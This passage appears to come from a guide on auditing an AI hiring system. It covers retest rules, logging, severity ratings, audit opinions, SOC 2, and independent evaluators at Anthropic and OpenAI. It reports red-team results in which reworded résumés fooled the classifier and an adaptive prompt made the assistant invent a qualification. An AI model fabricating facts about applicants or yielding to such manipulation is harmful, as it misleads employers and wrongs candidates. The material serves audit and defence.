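Under A&A-03, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors look for policies that trigger a new audit after significant changes, such as updates, retraining or a shift in how people use the model. DoD wants teams to define the conditions for retraining before a model goes into operation. The hiring company needs a list that says which tests follow from which change:

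| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the classifier | Fixed résumés for score changes; evasion test if the change in risk is significant; privacy tests if the data source or training method changed |
| An update alters text extraction | Fixed résumés through the upload page, then the evasion test if scores move |
| The supplier replaces the language model | The fixed set of malicious résumés, then adaptive attacks |
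| The assistant gains a tool or access to more files | Permission tests and prompt attacks, both before release |
| A drift alarm goes off without a known change | Search for the cause; accuracy on newly reviewed résumés |
| Researchers publish a relevant attack | That attack on the current version |

Small changes can add up without triggering a retest. If the company retests only when a retrained classifier changes more than 0.5% of outcomes on its fixed résumés, none of six retrainings that each change 0.4% would be retested, though together they could change up to 2.4%. The company should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not with the one being replaced.

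#### Updates from a supplier

A supplier can change the assistant's language model without the company doing anything. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases and check new features before they went live.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has rules the company could borrow for its contract. Adding a new AI capability that affects customer data in a different way, for example by training on it, is a "transformative" change, and the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting. Adding a model to an already approved AI service is "adaptive" as long as customer data doesn't reach new services, and the provider must tell its customers no later than 10 business days after finishing. Routine fixes and improvements need no notice.

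These categories work well for data security but less well for behaviour. During a two-week delay, a model that the company has never tested could give thousands of answers. The company should ask for notice before any model change, a fixed version that changes only with the company's consent, and a period when both the old and new versions are available for comparison.

If the supplier refuses, the company can ask the assistant the same 100 questions every day. Suppose it normally answers 95% correctly, and 10 or more errors set off an alarm. If the answers are independent, false alarms would occur about once in 35 days. A drop to 85% would set off the alarm on the first day about 94% of the time, but a drop to 92% would do so only about 28% of the time. The daily test is a reasonable defence against a bad update, but a poor one against a slightly worse model or a new weakness to injection.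 When the alarm goes off, the company needs to be able to switch the assistant off until it has repeated the attack tests.

### Full logs and data minimisation

LOG-15 and LOG-16 call for records of all inputs and outputs, but privacy rules require the company to keep no more personal data than it needs. A complete log of the hiring system would contain a second copy of 200,000 applications a year, plus all the assistant's outputs about them. Rao and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone.

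The controls don't resolve this conflict. For LOG-15, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that logs leave out sensitive research data unless the provider needs the data and protects them, but job applications are sensitive in a different way. LOG-08 covers tools for removing sensitive details from logs or replacing them with tokens. One step for LOG-16 is to confirm that providers use output logs to train safety filters or improve models. An auditor of the hiring company shouldn't apply that step automatically, because training on the logs would be a new purpose and would need its own legal basis.

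Most monitoring doesn't need the full text, so the company can keep different records for different periods:

| Record | What it is for | Possible retention |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants in each score band | Measuring drift | Several years |
| Application number, model version, score and time | Tracing decisions and matching scores with later outcomes | Until outcomes are known and the period for complaints has ended |
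| Extracted text and the assistant's answers | Investigating attacks and replaying data | 90 days, or longer for an open investigation |

Retention periods have to be long enough for the tests. If interview results take up to four months and the company deletes its scores after 30 days, nobody can calculate the classifier's accuracy. If it deletes the extracted text after 90 days, an annual auditor can rerun the classifier on only the last quarter's text. The company could have someone independent rerun the classifier every quarter and keep the results without the text.

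The leak check also has to run on the original text, before the company removes personal details and stores the record. If the company strips all phone numbers from the log first, the tester will not find the planted one, even if the assistant leaked it.

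## Reaching an opinion and knowing what it supports

The auditor of the hiring system now has mixed test results. The upload page blocks bad files, but a tester got many reworded résumés past the classifier, and nobody at the company has examined the internals of the supplier's language model. The auditor has to turn these results into findings, and the findings into an opinion that the tests can support.

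### Sorting and rating the findings

Suppose the company's security plan contains 120 controls, and the auditor concludes that 116 of them work. These are the other four:

| Control | What the auditor found | What went wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOG-14, failures of monitoring | Nobody receives a notice when the feed of scores stops | The control is missing | Medium |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Staff closed seven of ten sampled alerts without evidence | The control exists on paper, but staff do not carry it out | High |
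| SI-10, extended to the wording of résumés | The checks ran on every résumé, but 41 of 300 reworded résumés crossed the cut-off (limit 8) | The control operates but fails its purpose | High |
| SI-19(6), differential privacy | Training adds noise, but the canary test refutes the claim of ε = 2 | The control operates but fails its purpose | Medium |

These failures need different remedies. The company can fix LOG-14 by setting up an alert, and CA-7 by assigning someone to check how staff close alerts. The SI-10 checks already run on every résumé, so the company has to change the classifier, add human review or accept the risk.

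The SI-10 finding also depended on how the plan was written. If the plan had not listed the wording of résumés among the inputs, the auditor could have reported the problem only as an observation, meaning a problem outside the agreed criteria. The audit of the assistant did lead to an observation. The assistant withstood the 300 prepared attacks that the plan requires, but not a tester who adapted their attacks. No control failed, but the official who authorises the system still needs to know about this weakness.

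The auditor should agree the severity scale with the company before testing. A sensible scale is based on how many people a failure could affect, how badly, and which other safeguards would limit the damage. A rate of 41 in 300 is about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 18%. That rate equals about 22,000 of last year's 160,000 rejected applicants, so a "high" rating is easy to justify. The privacy fault is rated only "medium" because only two engineers can open the model file. If the company sent the file to a consultant, the rating would have to rise.

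The effort a fix takes shouldn't affect the rating, though it can affect which fixes are made first. Engineers can set up the missing alert in an afternoon, so there is no reason to leave it until the harder problems are solved.

### Residual risk, remedies and dates

Control CA-5 requires a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with the planned remedy and date for each. The entry for the SI-10 finding could look like this:

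| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of recruitment technology |
| Interim measure | Recruiters read each résumé before inviting the applicant: about 10,000 résumés in three months, or 330 hours at two minutes each |
| Remedy | Engineers retrain the classifier with reworded résumés by 31 January 2027 |
| Evidence for closing | No more than 8 of a fresh sample of 300 cross the cut-off, by 28 February |
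| Residual risk | The personnel director accepts it until 28 February |

Companies tend to write the fourth row badly. "Filter installed" shows that engineers did some work, but the weakness may still be there. Dates matter too, because a company that leaves a finding "in progress" for three years has in effect accepted the risk without anyone signing for it.

The director also needs a rough idea of how many applicants could get past the cut-off this way. If 2% of the rejected applicants, or 3,200 people, reworded their résumés as skilfully as the tester, about 440 of them would cross it at the measured rate. Even after a successful retest, the true rate could be as high as 5%, in which case 160 would cross. Most real applicants would do worse than the tester, who saw the scores.

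### A draft opinion

Financial auditors use four standard opinions, which also work fairly well for audits of AI systems. An unqualified opinion means the system meets the criteria, and a qualified opinion means it meets them except for named problems. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread enough to undermine the whole. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence to decide issues a disclaimer.

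A single verdict on the hiring system would blend a sound upload page with a classifier that people can fool. The auditor can avoid this by giving a qualified opinion on the controls as a group and separate conclusions on the main claims:

> The auditor assessed version 7 of the résumé classifier and the recruiters' assistant from 1 September to 30 October 2026, against the 120 controls in the company's security plan of 3 August. During the assessment the controls were in place and worked as the plan requires, except for LOG-14, CA-7, SI-10 and SI-19(6). The evidence does not support the company's robustness claim for the classifier. A tester who saw the score after each of 20 attempts lifted 41 of 300 rejected résumés over the cut-off without changing any facts, and the plan allows 8. The company's claim of differential privacy at ε = 2 is wrong, but the privacy test does not show how much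 the classifier reveals about a typical applicant. The assistant withstood 300 prepared attacks, but a tester who adapted the attacks found one wording that made it invent a qualification in 7 of 10 runs. The server refused every action outside the assistant's permissions. The auditor could only query the supplier's language model and gives no opinion on its training or internal safeguards. The audit did not cover whether the classifier ranks applicants fairly. All results apply to the versions and attacks listed in the annex.

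A few weeks later, this might appear on the company's careers page:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our AI hiring system is secure, robust and private. It passed 97% of checks, and experts failed to manipulate it in 300 attempts.

Both figures are real, which makes the statement harder to challenge. But 97% is the share of controls that worked (116 of 120), and it doesn't reflect how serious the four failures were. It would be the same if they had concerned screen locks. The 300 attempts are the prepared attacks on the assistant and exclude the later attack that succeeded. "Robust" and "private" contradict the auditor's findings. The statement also has no date or version number, so it may stay online through several retrainings. The engagement letter can prevent much of this by allowing the company to quote the opinion only in full or in wording the auditor has approved.

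### What other reports and certificates cover

The draft opinion belongs in a security assessment report, which sets out the assessor's findings for each control. The plan of action accompanies the report. Customers and suppliers often exchange other documents instead, which are easy to overinterpret.

SOC 2 reports are probably the most common audit reports among American technology suppliers. A firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) examines a service provider's controls over its customers' data, following standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

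According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, and is meant only for readers who know enough about the system. The article adds that examiners never use the term "compliance". The Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the report is not a certification either.

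| Document | Who issues it | What it supports | Must anyone attack the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment report with plan of action | The assessor | Findings on each selected control, and what the owner plans to fix | Only if the selected controls or the assessment plan call for it |
| SOC 2 Type I | A CPA firm | Suitable design of the controls on one date | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | A CPA firm | Suitable design, and operation over a period | No |
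| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | A management system that conforms to the standard | No |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company itself | The company's own answers to a questionnaire | No independent attack |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | A third-party auditor | An outside check and certification | The provider should test its model under MDS-07; the auditor reviews the results |

None of these documents automatically involves an outsider trying to fool the model. A supplier could include such tests among its controls. A Type II auditor would then check that the tests took place, but might not check the quality of the attacks.

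If the assistant's supplier sends a SOC 2 Type II report, the hiring company should first read the system description, because the report may cover the supplier's billing platform but not the language model. It should then check that the report's period covers the model version in use. The exceptions are worth reading even if the overall opinion is favourable, as are the controls the supplier expects its customers to run.

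### How audits of algorithms have performed

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, developed a framework of basic requirements for algorithms, which the Dutch government had lacked. In an early audit of this kind, it applied the framework to nine algorithms the government was using, including one that sends traffic fines to the right address and one that helps to award housing benefit. Six of the nine did not meet the requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

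Two-thirds is an alarming share, but it isn't an estimate for the whole government. The Netherlands Court of Audit's full report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), explains that the auditors used a risk analysis to choose the nine. The result still shows that auditors can use a fairly basic list to find real faults in systems that already affect people.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned against assuming that switching off an algorithm is safe. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which means civil servants have to do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. Without its classifier, the hiring company would likewise need recruiters to spend about 6,700 hours a year reading 200,000 résumés at two minutes each, and tired recruiters make mistakes.

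Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider investigation, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimental. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. These figures can't show whether the nine earlier algorithms improved, because the investigation covered a much larger group and used different questions.

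Its most useful warning for an auditor is that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The hiring company could do so by calling its classifier "decision support". An auditor who accepts that label may never test the model.

#### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with the kind of system in the worked example. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates in the city needs an independent bias audit every year and must publish a summary of it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. A company that invites the top 20% of candidates by score would probably meet at least one of these conditions.

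The State Comptroller examined how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues.

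The auditors' potential violations are unproven, but the gap between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

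Better enforcement wouldn't broaden these audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the hiring company invites 22% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.82. A classifier could have a perfect ratio of 1 even if anyone could fool it with a few stock phrases.

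### Reports from a template

In 2026 the accounting profession began to worry openly about the SOC 2 reports it produces. Dozens of software vendors now help companies collect evidence for these reports, and some promise results in weeks or hours. The software can be an improvement, since it pulls records directly from a client's systems and people no longer have to email screenshots. But some vendors also refer clients to accounting firms, and one experienced examiner told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo.

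The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, deepdelver, describes a group of customers who became suspicious because getting "compliant" had taken so little work. Delve denied the claims when customers asked about them, and they remain allegations.

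The AICPA's response doesn't depend on whether they are true. Accounting firms already have their work checked by other accountants, which is called peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a template looks fine until somebody compares it with another. It advises reviewers who see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical regardless of the client, the work does not meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned to begin contacting the leaders of these reviews early in the process in June 2026.

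Some of the critics have a commercial interest because they work for established firms that lose business to cheaper ones. KPMG, which sells audits, advises companies in its brochure *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) to avoid auditors with a templated approach. Nobody seems to know what share of SOC 2 reports is affected, but the AICPA's new checks suggest that it regards the problem as more than a few bad reports.

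A reader with only one report can check whether it would still make sense if the hiring company's name were replaced with a hospital's. An audit of a résumé classifier should mention résumés, the cut-off and a model version. If it describes only access reviews and staff training, the auditor probably didn't spend much time on the classifier.

### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

The evidence on whether certification reduces breaches is thin, and a simple comparison wouldn't settle it. Suppose 1,000 certified companies report 30 breaches in a year and 1,000 uncertified ones report 50. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, in which case the certificate didn't cause the difference. But certified companies may also be better at noticing breaches. If they notice 90% and the others notice 50%, the true figures are about 33 and 100, and the reported numbers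 understate the difference.

A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that certified later. It would also need incident data that doesn't depend on each company's own detection, which is hard to find.

There is even less evidence that certification reduces incidents in AI systems, so a sales brochure's promise that it will is a guess. ISO/IEC 42001 is still new, and breach statistics would miss many of the relevant failures anyway. If 400 applicants word their applications to get past the hiring classifier, no data leaves the company and nobody reports a breach.

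### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor can run every test properly and still write an uncritical report, because the client pays the fee, helps to set the scope and criteria, and can keep the report private. The Journal of Accountancy warns that an accountant's independence is open to question if the accountant accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the platform that refers the client promises a favourable outcome.

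Two AI developers tried a different arrangement in late 2026 by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

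A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and METR described its own in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

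| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Extensive non-public information | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

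Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the deal.

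The redaction rights have already made a difference. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's reasoning without being able to check it. At least they know that evidence is missing, because METR had the right to say so.

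These restrictions didn't prevent disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that can publish only the audits it likes would probably have left out the finding about the threshold.

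Any of this hardly fits the definition of an audit in NIST's glossary, which requires agreed criteria. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The hiring company can still easily copy some of the terms. It could give its auditor the right to list every request the company refused and to send the full report straight to the board. The fee should be fixed in advance and not depend on the result.

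### The case for auditing controls anyway

Most companies would be wrong to respond to these weaknesses by skipping the controls and paying somebody to attack the model instead, because many failures are much more ordinary. For example, the auditor might compare the list of people who left the hiring company last year with its user accounts, and find that 3 of 40 can still open the archive of past applications. No attack on the classifier would reveal this, and the company can close the accounts the same day.

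Audits also force a company to decide who is responsible for what. Before the audit, the engineers may have assumed that the recruiters were checking high-scoring résumés, while the recruiters assumed that the classifier had already caught the cheats. The plan of action makes one named person responsible for each weakness, because a problem that belongs to two departments can easily go unfixed for years.

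The records are useful long after the audit. New York's Comptroller could recheck the city's work because employers had to publish their audit summaries, and METR could dispute Anthropic's judgement because the company had set a threshold and written down its assessment. If a rejected applicant complains in 2028, an investigator could use the records to find out which version scored her, how easily people could fool that version, and who accepted the risk.

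The same records could also help her lawyer. Managers know this, and some will prefer a phrase like "some risk of manipulation remains" to a figure of 14%. The auditor should insist on the figure, because without it no investigator could judge whether accepting the risk was reasonable.
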